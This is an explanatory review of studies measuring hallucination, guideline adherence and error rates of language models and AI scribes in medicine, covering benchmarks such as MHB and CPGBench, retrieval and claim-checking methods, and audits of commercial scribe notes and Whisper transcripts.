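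GPT-4o elaborated on 53% of the invented details when it was handling a case, but accepted only 10.6% of the false claims when the prompt asked it to judge them. The comparison is rough because the falsehoods differed, but it suggests that a model's ability to spot an error is a poor guide to whether it will mention one during another task, such as summarising a record. If a summariser repeats the advice about cold milk, it agrees with the record and so has not hallucinated by the definitions that Shah and colleagues use. If it drops the advice without comment, the doctor never learns that the patient went home with it. The summariser is useful if it reports the advice and flags it, but a test that only has the model judge whether claims are correct does not measure this.

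### Fourteen kinds of trap

*MHB* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), presented at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence, is a broader benchmark. It has 4,695 test items and 14 kinds of trap, including invented drugs, non-existent guidelines, facts that contradict the source, unsafe recommendations and outdated treatments.

The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro write the traps. For one part of the benchmark, it rewrote medical conversations from HealthBench, a set of 5,000 that OpenAI published. It could change the assistant's earlier messages as well as the user's. In one example, a user reports severe chest pain and sweating. In the original conversation, the assistant said to call the emergency services. In the rewritten version, it blames stress and suggests resting at home, and the user then asks how best to rest. To pass, the tested model has to contradict advice it appears to have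 given earlier.

For the other part, Gemini wrote questions that unaltered published case reports could not answer. One question was what the "CRHI", an index that does not exist, would be for a patient's tumour and how it should guide treatment. Sixty physicians from leading Chinese hospitals reviewed the traps and the marking criteria, and sent back criteria that did not fit.

Each item has about four criteria, and DeepSeek-R1 grades answers against them. The hallucination rate is the share of criteria that an answer fails. For the CRHI question, an answer must reject CRHI as a standard index, avoid inventing values or uses for it, and discuss the patient's kidney function. An answer that rejects the index and invents nothing, but omits kidney function, therefore has a hallucination rate of 33%.

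Claude 4 Sonnet had the lowest rate, 29.1%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro at 33.3%. Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3 had rates of 57.5% and 59.0%. These rates are the share of scoring criteria each model failed, so 29.1% does not mean that Claude fabricated something in 29.1% of its answers. The rates also depend on the mix of tasks. Claude failed 16.5% of the criteria in conversations and 34.6% on case reports, where Gemini did slightly better. The published rates imply that about 70% of all the criteria belong to the case reports. If the two tasks had equal weight, Claude's overall rate would be about 26%.

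Gemini and DeepSeek were also among the six models tested. A model may more easily detect traps it wrote, and a model used for grading may score its own answers too generously. Physicians reviewed the questions and criteria, which limits the first problem more than the second.

The fabricated details that most models accepted included non-existent guidelines and papers. An answer that reasons carefully from a fictitious guideline looks like guideline adherence, and a clinician can't tell that the guideline doesn't exist without trying to find it.

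### An invented citation and an invented protocol

Lu and colleagues note that their score records whether a hallucination is present but not how much harm it could do. Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, measured how much difference that omission makes. They put 100 orthodontics questions to five models in May and June 2026. Forty-five contained something invented, such as a bracket system, a measurement index or a reference credited to a real author.

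They then sorted the errors by what would happen if a clinician believed them. An invented treatment protocol could change what happens to the patient, so they called it clinically consequential. A clinician who tried to buy an invented appliance would waste time and money. An untraceable citation would make the advice harder to check but would not change it.

Of the 500 answers, 449 (89.8%) contained at least one hallucination, but only 65 (13.0%) contained a clinically consequential one. The table gives the percentages for each model. Its first column counts every citation that the researchers' software failed to verify, and the second counts only those that it searched for and did not find.

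| Model | Any hallucination | Any hallucination, stricter citation rule | Clinically consequential |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 50% | 10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 64% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 95% | 79% | 15% |
| GPT-4o | 96% | 78% | 13% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 100% | 16% |

The first column mostly reflects how the models cite. Llama gave 10.8 citations per answer, and the software could not find 48.9% of them. Claude gave 3.0 per answer, and the software could not find 15.8%. The gap between these models is 27 points in the first column but 6 points on clinically consequential errors, where no pair of models differs reliably. The study was too small to rule out a real difference of that size.

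Automated counting inflated the totals further. The software classed 78 answers as hallucinated only because a database request had failed. No longer counting them as hallucinations lowers the rate from 89.8% to 74.2%. The software also flagged 53 answers for unsupported numbers. The two orthodontists read these answers and found a wrong number in nine. Most of the others gave an acceptable figure without a source.

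The 13.0% depends on the researchers' ranking of harm, which no outside clinician checked against the answers. They tried five other definitions, and the broadest, which counts everything except bare citation errors, gives 43.6%. So the gap between the two kinds of count remains, but its size depends on the definition.

Allaf and Ozcan treat invented citations as harmful because a false reference takes away the reader's means of checking. In prescribing, a false reference may also persuade someone to accept a dose, as when a chatbot credits a reduced dose of nitrofurantoin to a nonexistent NICE guideline. Their scheme has no category for omissions, so an answer that gives the right drug but leaves out the kidney function threshold would count as clean.

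### From the trap to the clinic

The orthodontic audit also shows how far a headline rate depends on the number of traps. Clinically consequential errors appeared in 26.7% of answers to questions with an invented element and in 1.8% of answers to the rest. With 45 trapped questions in 100, that works out at 13.0% overall. If only 5 questions in 100 contained an invention, the same models would have an overall rate of about 3%:

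0.05 × 26.7% + 0.95 × 1.8% ≈ 3.0%

The 1.8% figure is only illustrative. The coding rules counted an invented protocol only where the question already contained an invention, so the figure excludes any protocol that a model made up unprompted. The share of questions containing a falsehood in real use is also unknown, because none of these experiments was designed to measure it. The 66% rate on planted falsehoods indicates what may happen once a falsehood is in the prompt, but a hospital cannot use it alone to estimate how often its doctors will meet a fabrication.

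The tests may be too easy in one respect. A model can recognise the planted details, such as an invented disease or a bad recommendation, from medical knowledge alone. In practice, many false premises would be plausible, such as an eGFR of 38 mistyped as 83. Medical knowledge alone cannot expose that error, so a model that passed every test described so far could still prescribe based on the wrong value.

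Tests that plant no false details find different errors. In *Benchmarking GPT-5 in radiation oncology*, four experts rated GPT-5's treatment advice for cancer cases that contained no planted falsehoods. Most of the hallucinations were small departures within plausible recommendations, rather than invented drugs or references. GPT-5 repeatedly suggested zoledronic acid, a drug that protects bone, at 4 mg every six months for three years. That schedule exists for osteoporosis, but cancer specialists usually give the drug every 3 to 12 weeks. One expert called the suggestion a hallucination, and the other three called it incorrect. A planted-detail test would not have caught this error, which resembles a misapplied guideline more than a fabrication.

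Ogundoyin, Ikram and Masood (2026), in *Do No Harm?*, sampled 1,500 publicly available custom medical chatbots from OpenAI's store. They asked each chatbot a question from a medical exam benchmark five times and scored the answers automatically. Between 25% and 30% of the chatbots had low factual accuracy. Among the 1,000 most used, accuracy had almost no correlation with the number of conversations or with reviews. These percentages are shares of chatbots rather than of answers, and a chatbot can score low because of errors other than hallucination.

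Because of differences like these, Heydari and Alavi did not pool results in their review. Only five of their sources were empirical studies of hallucination or model output. An average of the rates in this literature would mix failed marking criteria, accepted myths and missing citations.

The planted-falsehood figures also describe models that newer ones have replaced, and GPT-5's result is a reason not to assume that a newer model will do better without a warning. *Millions Ask Chatbots About Their Health. Too Many Answers Could Hurt Them* (Klaus and MacCarthy, 2026) reports more recent results on harm from NOHARM, a benchmark of 100 clinical cases that a panel of 29 physicians developed. GPT-5.5 did best, with advice that could cause severe harm 8.9% of the time, and Llama 4 Maverick did worst, at 24.5%. These are not fabrication rates, because incomplete advice can also cause severe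 harm.

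## Laboratory tests of guideline adherence

To test adherence, researchers need to know what the model should have advised. Some compare its advice with the treatment that real patients received, some compare it with a single recommendation, and some ask experts to judge the whole reply. Depending on the method, the same model can look mediocre in one study and excellent in another.

### Appendectomy without antibiotics

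*Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models* (Hager, Jungmann and colleagues, 2024) tested three versions of Llama 2 on the records of 2,400 patients who came to an American emergency department with abdominal pain. Each patient had appendicitis, pancreatitis, an inflamed gallbladder or diverticulitis (a bowel inflammation). Each model started with only the patient's account of the illness and had to request the physical examination, blood tests and scans before giving a diagnosis and treatment plan. The researchers then checked whether the plan included the treatments that guidelines call for and that the patient had received.

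For appendicitis, the models recommended removing the appendix for about 97% of the patients who had that operation. They recommended antibiotics for only 6% to 26% of the patients who received them. Wrong diagnoses can't explain the difference, because the percentages cover only patients whom the model diagnosed correctly. The plans were short, though, and some may have left out antibiotics because surgeons routinely give them with the operation.

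The models also often failed at a more basic step, recognizing when a laboratory result was low. Even when Hager and colleagues supplied the normal range with each result, the models labelled only 27% to 70% of the low results as low. A model that can't identify 38 as below 45 can't apply the kidney threshold for nitrofurantoin, even if it can state the rule.

These results are now mainly of historical interest, because Llama 2 dates from 2023 and the rules on using the patient data kept GPT-4 and other commercial models out of the study. But the study scored each treatment separately, which most later tests don't do, and so showed which half of the guidance the models dropped.

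### Conversations cut off before the advice

CPGBench, the benchmark by Tan and colleagues, covers far more of medicine. The researchers collected 6,115 documents from nine countries and regions and two international organisations. They used GPT-4o to remove position papers and other documents that were not proper guidelines, and dropped everything published before 2015. They took 32,155 recommendations from the remaining 3,418 guidelines.

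For each recommendation, DeepSeek-R1 wrote a conversation between a patient and a doctor in which the doctor applies it. The researchers used the conversation in two ways:

1. In the recognition test, a model reads the whole conversation, lists the guideline recommendations in it and names the guidelines they come from.
2. In the adherence test, software deletes the doctor's first turn that contains the recommendation, along with everything after it. The model has to write the doctor's next turn and gets no other instructions.

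GPT-4o then compares each output with the original recommendation and scores it 1 or 0. The last column of the table covers 6,632 recommendations that the researchers class as safety-critical, meaning that omitting or delaying them could cause severe harm or death within hours to days. One example is giving adrenaline for anaphylaxis.

| Model | Recognised | Named the guideline | Applied | Applied, safety-critical only |
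| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 79% | 30% | 63% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90% | 13% | 50% | 49% |
| Baichuan-M2 32B | 71% | 5% | 49% | 48% |
| Qwen3 32B | 85% | 8% | 46% | 44% |
| GPT-4o | 83% | 8% | 42% | 39% |
| Qwen3 4B | 72% | 4% | 37% | 33% |
| Huatuo-o1 7B | 77% | 4% | 30% | 25% |
| Llama 3 8B | 79% | 5% | 22% | 17% |

GPT-5 recognised 79.5% of the recommendations and applied 63.2%, a gap of 16.3 percentage points. For DeepSeek-R1 the gap was 39.6 points. Each gap is the minimum share of all recommendations that the model recognised but failed to apply. The actual share could be higher, because the model may have applied some recommendations it did not recognise. The maximum is the share it failed to apply, whether recognised or not, which is 36.8% for GPT-5. Dividing 16.3 and 36.8 by 79.5 shows that GPT-5 failed to apply between 20% and 46% of the recommendations it recognised.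 For DeepSeek-R1 the range is 44% to 56%.

All eight models applied fewer of the safety-critical recommendations, but the drop was small, between 1.3 and 5.1 points. GPT-5's gap between recognising and applying recommendations widened from 16.3 to 25.6 points, mostly because it recognised more of the safety-critical ones (up 7.4 points) and partly because it applied fewer (down 1.9 points). It is still worrying that the models did no better when lives were at stake.

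The low scores for naming the guideline come from a strict test of memory. The models could not search, and a title with a key part missing scored 0. For example, "Colposcopy Quality Improvement Committee national guidelines" fails because the real title also includes the delivery of colposcopy services. A clinician could probably still find the document from this incomplete title, although many wrong titles will have been less helpful.

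### Whether the failures are selective adherence

Tan and colleagues interpret the difference between recognising guidelines and applying them as a gap between knowing and doing, which would make it evidence of selective adherence. But the recognition test is a poor measure of what a model knows. The doctor in the conversation has already given the advice, so a model can list it just by summarising the text. Llama 3 8B, a very small model, did as well as GPT-5 on this test, which suggests that it measures reading comprehension more than medical knowledge. DeepSeek-R1 had the highest score on conversations it had written. Asking each model directly for the rule would be a better comparison.

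A different problem with the adherence test is that it scores only one turn. Suppose the woman with cystitis describes her symptoms and asks what to take, without mentioning her kidneys. A reply that only asks about her kidney function would score 0, although a careful prescriber would want to know. One example the researchers gave the judge is similar. The guideline recommends screening adults with Down syndrome for diabetes every three years from the age of 30, using one of two named blood tests. The example reply proposes unspecified blood tests and a physical examination, after which the doctor will decide on the next steps. It scores 0, though the doctor might have named the right test in a later turn.

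Clinicians who reviewed a sample of 1,500 conversations mostly thought the cut-off point was fair. For every country and organisation in the sample, they gave full marks to more than 92% of the conversations for leading naturally to the recommendation. So it is reasonable to expect the recommendation in the next turn, but other replies could be reasonable too.

In other ways the scoring is lenient. Under its instructions, the judge should not fail a reply mainly for leaving out the patients or circumstances that a recommendation applies to. In unclear cases, a reply passes if it matches more than half of the recommendation. If the guideline advises against something, a reply can pass by not mentioning it. A reply that recommended nitrofurantoin for three days and left out the kidney threshold would therefore probably pass, even though it is a clear example of selective adherence.

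The best evidence of partial adherence comes from the human check on the judge, GPT-4o. Clinicians and medical students marked 600 replies from the eight models and could give half marks for a partial match. They gave half marks to about 44% of the replies, more often than they gave full marks or zero. GPT-4o could only give 0 or 1, and it failed 57% of these partial matches and passed the rest. So partial adherence may well be the most common result in CPGBench, but the headline percentages don't show it. The half marks don't show what was missing, which could be a dose, a condition or a minor detail.

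Tan and colleagues also left those replies out when they measured how well the judge agrees with people on adherence, using only replies that the human markers scored 0 or 1. They report a Cohen's kappa of 0.70, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.84 for recognising recommendations and 0.62 for naming guidelines.

A model can pass without knowing the guideline. GPT-4o passed on some recommendations published after its release, so the researchers read 20 of these cases. Some of the new guidelines repeated old advice, such as yearly flu vaccination for everyone over six months old. In one case, the guideline recommended a specific immunotherapy, tebentafusp, for a rare eye cancer, and GPT-4o passed by mentioning that "immunotherapy or targeted treatments" might be an option.

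All eight models are more than a year old, so the percentages are a poor guide to how models now in use perform. The weaknesses in the scoring would affect newer models' results in the same way.

### Comparison with clinicians

CPGBench has no human baseline. Doctors asked to write the next turn in the same conversations might also include only half of the recommendations.

*Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau et al., 2026) compared five LLMs with 51 Kenyan medical graduates. Kenyan nurses described cases from their own work, and the graduates and models wrote advice for the nurses. Six family physicians rated the answers to 507 cases from 1 to 5 without being told who or what had written them. For alignment with guidelines, the graduates averaged 2.86 and the models between 4.25 and 4.72. The difference was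 larger for omission of critical information, where a higher score means fewer omissions. The graduates scored 2.58 and the models 4.16 to 4.68.

The models and clinicians had different instructions, however. The prompt told the models to answer as a professor of primary healthcare and to use local guidelines where appropriate. The clinicians were to advise a nurse as they normally would, and more than half had been practising for less than a year. Their handwritten answers had a median length of 100 words, while the models' medians ranged from 377 to 1,015 words, which left much more room for guideline recommendations. The physicians gave both groups similar scores for avoiding irrelevant content, so the extra length wasn't just padding. But it probably revealed which answers came from a model. The physicians also often disagreed with each other, with kappa values from −0.10 to 0.55.

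These problems are unlikely to explain the whole difference, but the study can't show how much of it comes from knowledge and how much from answer length and instructions. Limiting the models to 100 words would help separate these effects. Mwaniki and colleagues warn against reading the scores as a sign that models could replace clinicians. Studies of systems in routine use, such as one deployed in Kenyan clinics, can better show what happens with real patients.

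DeepSeek-R1 applied only half of the recommendations in CPGBench, yet scored at least 4.25 out of 5 for guideline alignment in the Kenyan study. These results are compatible because the Kenyan physicians judged whether a long answer as a whole was in line with guidelines, whereas CPGBench checks a reply for one particular recommendation. Physicians can rate an answer highly even if it omits the condition that matters most for the patient.

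### Errors in opposite directions

A single adherence percentage also doesn't show whether a model tends to allow too much or too little. In *How Reliably Do Large Language Models Reproduce Vital Pulp Therapy Guidelines?*, Güngör Us, Şahin Mantı and Kaya Mumcu (2026) studied this in dentistry. Vital pulp therapy keeps the living tissue inside a damaged tooth, which avoids a root canal, but it works only under certain conditions. The researchers turned a guideline into 26 yes-or-no questions and asked four models each one repeatedly over three days, with and without the prompt "You are an experienced endodontist."

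All the models were between 91% and 97% accurate. GPT-5's errors were mostly false positives, meaning it answered yes when the correct answer under the guideline was no. Without the prompt, it did this on 15.1% of the questions whose answer was no, compared with 1.6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. With the prompt, Gemini wrongly answered no to 10.2% of the questions whose answer was yes, up from 3.7%. These errors might lead a dentist relying on GPT-5 to try to save a tooth that needed a root canal, or one relying on the prompted Gemini to perform an unnecessary root canal.

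In the cystitis example, accepting nitrofurantoin at an eGFR of 38 would be a false positive, and the treatment might not work. Refusing it at an eGFR of 62 would be a false negative, which is usually less serious but deprives the patient of a good first choice and pushes the prescriber towards other antibiotics.

The effect of the prompt on Gemini was not statistically significant. The published percentages are consistent with 12 questions whose correct answer was yes, each asked nine times. If so, Gemini's errors rose from 4 to 11 out of 108, and a changed answer to one question could account for all seven additional errors. The evidence for GPT-5's tendency to say yes is stronger, because its 19 errors must involve at least three questions.

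These accuracy figures are much higher than those in CPGBench, partly because a yes-or-no question already contains the rule, so the model only has to confirm or reject it. In a conversation, the model first has to identify the rule as relevant.

### Giving the model the guideline

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is the usual remedy for gaps in a model's memory. Software splits a guideline into short passages and converts each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a clinician asks a question, the software converts it the same way, finds the passages with the most similar numbers, and adds those passages to the prompt.

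Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, measured what retrieval adds by asking five models 50 questions about a German guideline on oral cancer, with and without it. Their software combined a search by meaning with a keyword search, had another model re-rank the best 20 passages, and put the top five into the prompt. Claude Sonnet 5 scored the answers without being told which had used retrieval.

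Retrieval cut the share of answers with a hallucination from 42% to 4%. Accuracy rose by 0.64 points on a five-point scale, but most of the gain came from the weaker models. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, the accuracy gain was small and not statistically significant. Retrieval still reduced GPT-5's hallucinations, from 28% to 4% of answers. Average answer length also fell, from 484 words to 264.

The direction of the effect is convincing, but its size is less certain. Three surgeons also rated the answers, and they could tell which ones had used retrieval 98.5% of the time, even though Vollmer and colleagues had removed the citations to prevent this. The researchers checked Claude's scores against the same surgeons' ratings, so good agreement doesn't rule out a shared preference for answers based on retrieval. In an earlier round, human raters had found hallucinations in 1.3% of the answers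 that Mistral Small 3.2 gave without retrieval. Claude later put the figure for the same model at 36%.

Some of the remaining errors come from the search. The five retrieved passages included the right part of the guideline 92% of the time. When the researchers skipped the search and gave DeepSeek-V3.2 the correct section, it scored 4.96 out of 5 and did not hallucinate. In the earlier round, all the systems did worse on questions where the relevant information was scattered across the guideline. A version of ChatGPT with access to the guideline averaged 4.46 on easy questions and 3.54 on hard ones.

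Exceptions are especially easy to miss when information is scattered. If the software puts NICE's table of antibiotics in one passage and the note about multidrug-resistant bacteria in another, a search for "cystitis treatment" may find only the table. The model then gives the rule without the exception, even though its citation is correct. Retrieving a guideline also does not supply a patient's missing eGFR.

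Gemini 3.8 Flash sometimes failed to apply the guideline to the patient even when it had the full text, so a perfect search would not prevent every error.

### Checking the answer claim by claim

A system can also retrieve guideline passages after it has written an answer. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, tested this approach on four guidelines from the European Society of Cardiology. GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions from memory. GPT-4.1-mini, a cheaper model, split each answer into single claims and compared each claim with five retrieved passages. If a passage contradicted the claim, GPT-5.4 rewrote that part of the answer and the check began again, up to three times.

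The researchers ran the whole process three times with each of four search settings. They then reviewed all 606 claims that the checker had flagged on its first pass, and a physician confirmed that 284 (47%) were real hallucinations. Most of the others were correct claims that the checker had flagged by mistake. Some claims agreed with another source or a different version of the guideline.

The checker often flagged the same error more than once, so the 284 flags came from 59 distinct errors, which affected 39 of the 160 questions. In only 6 of the 59, the answer cited a part of the guideline for something that part did not contain. The others distorted real recommendations. In 25 cases, a number such as a threshold or a dose was wrong. In others, the answer overstated the strength of a recommendation or applied it to the wrong patients. For instance, an answer might say that a treatment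 "is recommended" when the guideline says only that doctors should consider it. Invented content was much less common than inexact content, at least for this strong model and these guidelines.

A single run caught 36% to 41% of the 59 errors, depending on the search settings, and three runs together caught 71% to 80%. The 59 exclude any errors that the checker never flagged, which makes it look better than it is. But each run started with a new answer from GPT-5.4, so some errors counted as missed may not have been in that answer, which makes the checker look worse.

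A more direct estimate comes from a blind review, in which the physician examined 100 claims that the checker had accepted and found five wrong. After adjusting for how they chose the sample, Masimov and colleagues estimate that 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong, or about 450 out of 14,274. By that estimate, the checker accepted more errors than the 284 it correctly flagged. The estimate is very uncertain, though, with a range of 95 to 963 wrong claims.

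The study reports that only 1.7% of final answers contained a genuine error, but this figure counts errors the checker still flagged at the end, not those it had wrongly accepted. Rewriting introduced 17 of the 49 genuine errors still flagged in the final answers, sometimes because the checker had rejected a correct claim and GPT-5.4 replaced it with a wrong one.

Running the check three times costs only a few cents more per question than running it once, so repeating it is worthwhile where missing an error would be serious, though it will also produce more false alarms. In this study, 56% of claims flagged under all four search settings were real hallucinations, compared with 26% of those flagged under only one, so a hospital could have a person review the most frequently flagged claims first.

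Repetition does not detect omissions, because the checker examines only what the answer contains. "Nitrofurantoin is a first-choice treatment for cystitis" would pass because NICE supports it, even though the kidney function threshold is missing. To detect that omission, the software would have to start from the guideline and check whether each condition appears in the answer.

### Quoting the guideline instead of rewriting it

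Another approach is to stop the model from writing the answer. In *Clean & Clear*, Ive, Jozsa and colleagues (2025) numbered the lines of guidelines from a London hospital and had a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, select the lines that answered a doctor's question. The model returned only the line numbers, and ordinary software printed those lines, so a dose could appear in the output only if it was in the guideline.

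The model can still select irrelevant lines. In tests on six guidelines, it found all the relevant lines, but on average only 43% of the lines it selected were relevant. For a hot, swollen joint, the figure was 10%.

*SafeLLM* (Ive, Jozsa and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with one that aimed to shorten answers by telling the model to copy the smallest safe set of sentences. Three clinicians from the research team reviewed the answers that the larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, gave to 96 questions.

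| Clinicians' verdict | Line selection | Smallest safe set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Just right | 62.5% | 51.0% |
| Minor omission | 8.3% | 18.8% |
| Major omission | 0% | 16.7% |
| Minor addition | 22.9% | 12.5% |
| Major addition | 6.2% | 1.0% |

Answers from line selection averaged 109 words, compared with 45 for the shorter version. For pericarditis, an inflammation around the heart, the shorter version gave the main treatment but left out the drug that protects the stomach and the follow-up with a cardiologist. Every sentence came straight from the guideline, so this was selective adherence without hallucination. The prompt had explicitly asked for safety-critical information, which suggests that asking for brevity can override a request for such information.

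Line selection works less well on long documents. On full NICE guidelines, which averaged about 5,200 words, line selection with GPT-5-mini produced answers averaging 441 words, which is a lot to read during a consultation. Ive and colleagues got shorter answers that covered slightly more of the medical terms by having one model draft an answer from memory and then look for guideline sentences that supported or corrected it.

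Quoting works well for the woman with cystitis as long as NICE's threshold and the drug's name are on the same line, because the model then can't quote one without the other. Line selection makes it harder to misstate a rule, but the clinician still has to apply it, in this case by noticing that 38 is below 45.

### When the guideline is wrong for the patient

Adherence is a good measure only if the guideline is right. Kohane objects in *Guideline Machines* that guidelines are dated or wrong for some patients. A system that always follows them would repeat their mistakes and still get a perfect adherence score.

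A model could fail CPGBench for following newer advice than the benchmark contains. The benchmark includes guidelines from as far back as 2015. Tan and colleagues left out documents marked as archived, but when a website gave no status they downloaded everything. In the cardiology study, 37 of the 606 flagged claims followed a different version of the guideline from the checker's. The checker's version was recent, so these mismatches usually point to outdated knowledge in the model. A benchmark with old guidelines would produce the same kind of mismatch when the model's knowledge was newer. Mwaniki and colleagues also acknowledge that some Kenyan clinicians may have scored poorly because they had sensibly adapted their advice to the drugs available and what patients could afford.

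Adherence still has value despite this objection. Tan and colleagues point out that most guidelines deal with common conditions and routine situations, and they regard following guidelines as a basic requirement. A model that omits the kidney threshold by mistake has not improved on the NICE guidance. However, the usual scoring does not distinguish this mistake from a departure made for a good reason.

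A fair test of justified deviation would need sets of cases that differ in only one or two facts. The table shows four versions of the cystitis case.

| What the record shows | What a good answer does |
| --- | --- |
| eGFR of 62 | Recommends nitrofurantoin |
| eGFR of 38 | Recommends pivmecillinam or fosfomycin, and explains why nitrofurantoin is unsuitable |
| eGFR of 38, severe reactions to both alternatives, and resistance only to trimethoprim | May recommend nitrofurantoin if it discloses the departure from NICE, gives the reason and advises a review |
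| No eGFR | Asks about kidney function before choosing |

A system that recommends nitrofurantoin to everyone names an acceptable drug in the first and third cases. A system that applies the threshold rigidly gets the first two right but has no recommendation for the third. Graders must score the drug, the disclosure and the reason separately to distinguish a justified deviation from a lucky omission. They must also check the reason against the record, because a system could otherwise get credit for inventing an allergy.

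The test would also need more than one turn, so that a system that asks for the eGFR can get it and complete its answer. Each case should come with a dated guideline, and several clinicians should decide which answers are acceptable before they see any output. They won't always agree, especially on the third case, so markers should accept any answer that a reasonable share of the clinicians would defend.

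Finally, the researchers would have to report results for routine and unusual cases separately. Patients who need a departure from the guideline are presumably a minority in most clinics. If they made up half of the test cases, a system that abandoned guidelines too readily could get a high overall score and still be dangerous for patients whose treatment should follow the guideline.

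## Audits of AI-written clinical notes

AI scribes write a growing share of the patient records that decision-support systems depend on. By June 2026, a Canadian programme that pays for scribe licences in primary care had supported more than 11.5 million patient encounters, according to the C.D. Howe Institute's *Scaling Up* (2026). Coiera and Fraile-Navarro (2026), in *AI Scribes*, point out that what a scribe writes in a note affects what other AI tools later find in the record. If a scribe invents an allergy, for example, a decision-support system that uses the record can give wrong advice even when it is working correctly.

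### From speech to note

An AI scribe transcribes the consultation, then uses an LLM to write the note from the transcript. Errors can enter at every point. The microphone misses anything nobody says aloud, such as the name on a box of tablets the patient holds up. The speech recogniser can get a drug name wrong or produce words during a silence. The LLM can add a typical finding under an empty heading, record a suggestion as a decision, or leave out something important to keep the note short.

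A note can match its transcript exactly and still misreport the consultation if the transcript contains speech recognition errors. Asgari and colleagues gave GPT-4 existing transcripts and compared its notes with them, so their figures cover only the LLM's errors. To include speech recognition errors, auditors have to play audio to the finished product and compare its note with an accurate transcript.

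### Invented speech in Whisper transcripts

Concern about the first step, transcription, arose mainly in 2024 and centered on Whisper, OpenAI's widely used speech-recognition model. Koenecke and colleagues ran more than 13,000 clips through it from AphasiaBank, a research collection of recordings of people with and without aphasia, a language disorder. According to *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026), about 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said. Of these inventions, 38% were explicitly harmful, for example because they added violence or implied a false authority. That is roughly 130 clips with invented text, about 50 of them harmful.

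Whisper hallucinated more in recordings with long pauses, according to *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026). Like an LLM, it generates its output piece by piece, and each piece depends partly on the text so far, so it can keep producing fluent sentences when the audio contains no speech. Consultations have many silences, such as when the doctor examines the patient or types.

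Burke and Schellmann reported in *AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things no one said* (Associated Press, October 2024) that the company Nabla had built its scribe on a version of Whisper adapted to medical language. Nabla estimated that the tool had transcribed 7 million medical visits. The company knew that Whisper could hallucinate and said it was addressing the problem. But its tool erased the original audio, for what it called data safety reasons, so nobody could check those transcripts against the recordings.

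In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) have since reduced the problem by adjusting the model's internal signals while it ran. The large version of Whisper had invented text for 87% of recordings that contained no speech. The adjustment cut this to 27% but made transcription of real speech slightly less accurate. An earlier test of the same version found invented text in only 40% of a different set of recordings without speech, so these rates depend heavily on the choice of sounds. They are also a poor guide to how often a scribe invents text in a consultation, where people talk most of the time.

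### Three commercial scribes on the same consultations

*One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed audit of finished products. The researchers ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes, A, B and C, and obtained 565 notes. Fifty-seven of the consultations were recordings of British clinicians with actors as patients, 45 were simulated American visits, and the researchers wrote the other 40. Scribes B and C listened to audio. Scribe A received transcripts and produced two notes per consultation, each using a different template. None of the scribes had access to a patient record.

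LLMs did most of the reviewing:

1. Claude Opus 5 read every note 12 times, looking for a particular type of error on 11 of the readings and for anything else on the twelfth. It proposed 13,678 errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to keep.
2. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 each tried to refute every remaining candidate, with the full note and transcript in front of them.
3. If the two disagreed, GPT-5.4 decided.

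The panel confirmed 618 errors in 177 notes, or 31.3% of those audited (95% confidence interval 27.0% to 35.6%). The 618 include many repeats, because the same error could turn up in several readings, and the researchers estimate that about 265 were distinct.

The overall rate depends on the mix of consultations. The rate was 43.4% for the British recordings but only 18.3% for consultations that the researchers had filled with traps, so the traps did not inflate the total. Real consultations are longer and messier than any of these, which makes the rate in a clinic hard to estimate.

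Fox works at Composo, which ran the study and sells tools for evaluating AI output. The researchers advise buyers of scribes to ask harder questions about evaluation, which is good for Composo's business. But they used none of the company's commercial products in the audit, and they published their prompts and all 618 findings. They did not publish the notes or name the scribes, so outsiders can repeat the method but can't check the figures for each product.

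### What the scribes got wrong

The table shows the five largest groups of errors and one small group that did not fit the researchers' classification. The number of distinct errors is approximate.

| Type of error | Distinct errors | Consultations | Scribes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invented name or sex | 49 | 34 | A, B, C |
| Wrong or missing allergies and drugs | 47 | 33 | A, B, C |
| Diagnosis spoken but left out | 32 | 22 | A |
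| Vague time turned into a calendar date | 20 | 17 | B, C |
| Examination recorded for a remote consultation | 13 | 10 | B, C |
| Retracted treatment recorded as given | 2 | 1 | A, B |

Some of the drug errors could directly affect treatment. A doctor prescribed up to two 500 mg tablets of paracetamol four times a day, but Scribe B recorded half that dose. Scribe C replaced Cetraben, a skin cream, with cetirizine, an antihistamine tablet, which looks like a misheard word. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible, but Scribe B recorded an allergy to aspirin. If the patient was having a heart attack, that entry could have led someone to withhold an important drug.

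The invented identities follow the same pattern of filling a gap instead of leaving it blank. One patient introduced himself as John Smith, and Scribe C described him as a 32-year-old woman. When another patient's name was inaudible, it used "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy drug. A scribe connected to the patient's record would normally have the right name. Without the invented identities and dates, the share of notes with an error falls from 31.3% to 24.8%. But the record can't supply an inaudible answer about a new symptom, so the tendency to fill gaps still matters.

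In the telephone consultations, Scribes B and C recorded what patients said as physical findings. One clinician said aloud that they would normally examine the patient at this point but could not, yet Scribe C's note still had an examination section describing the rash. If the woman with cystitis said by phone that her back didn't hurt, the equivalent error would be to record "no loin tenderness".

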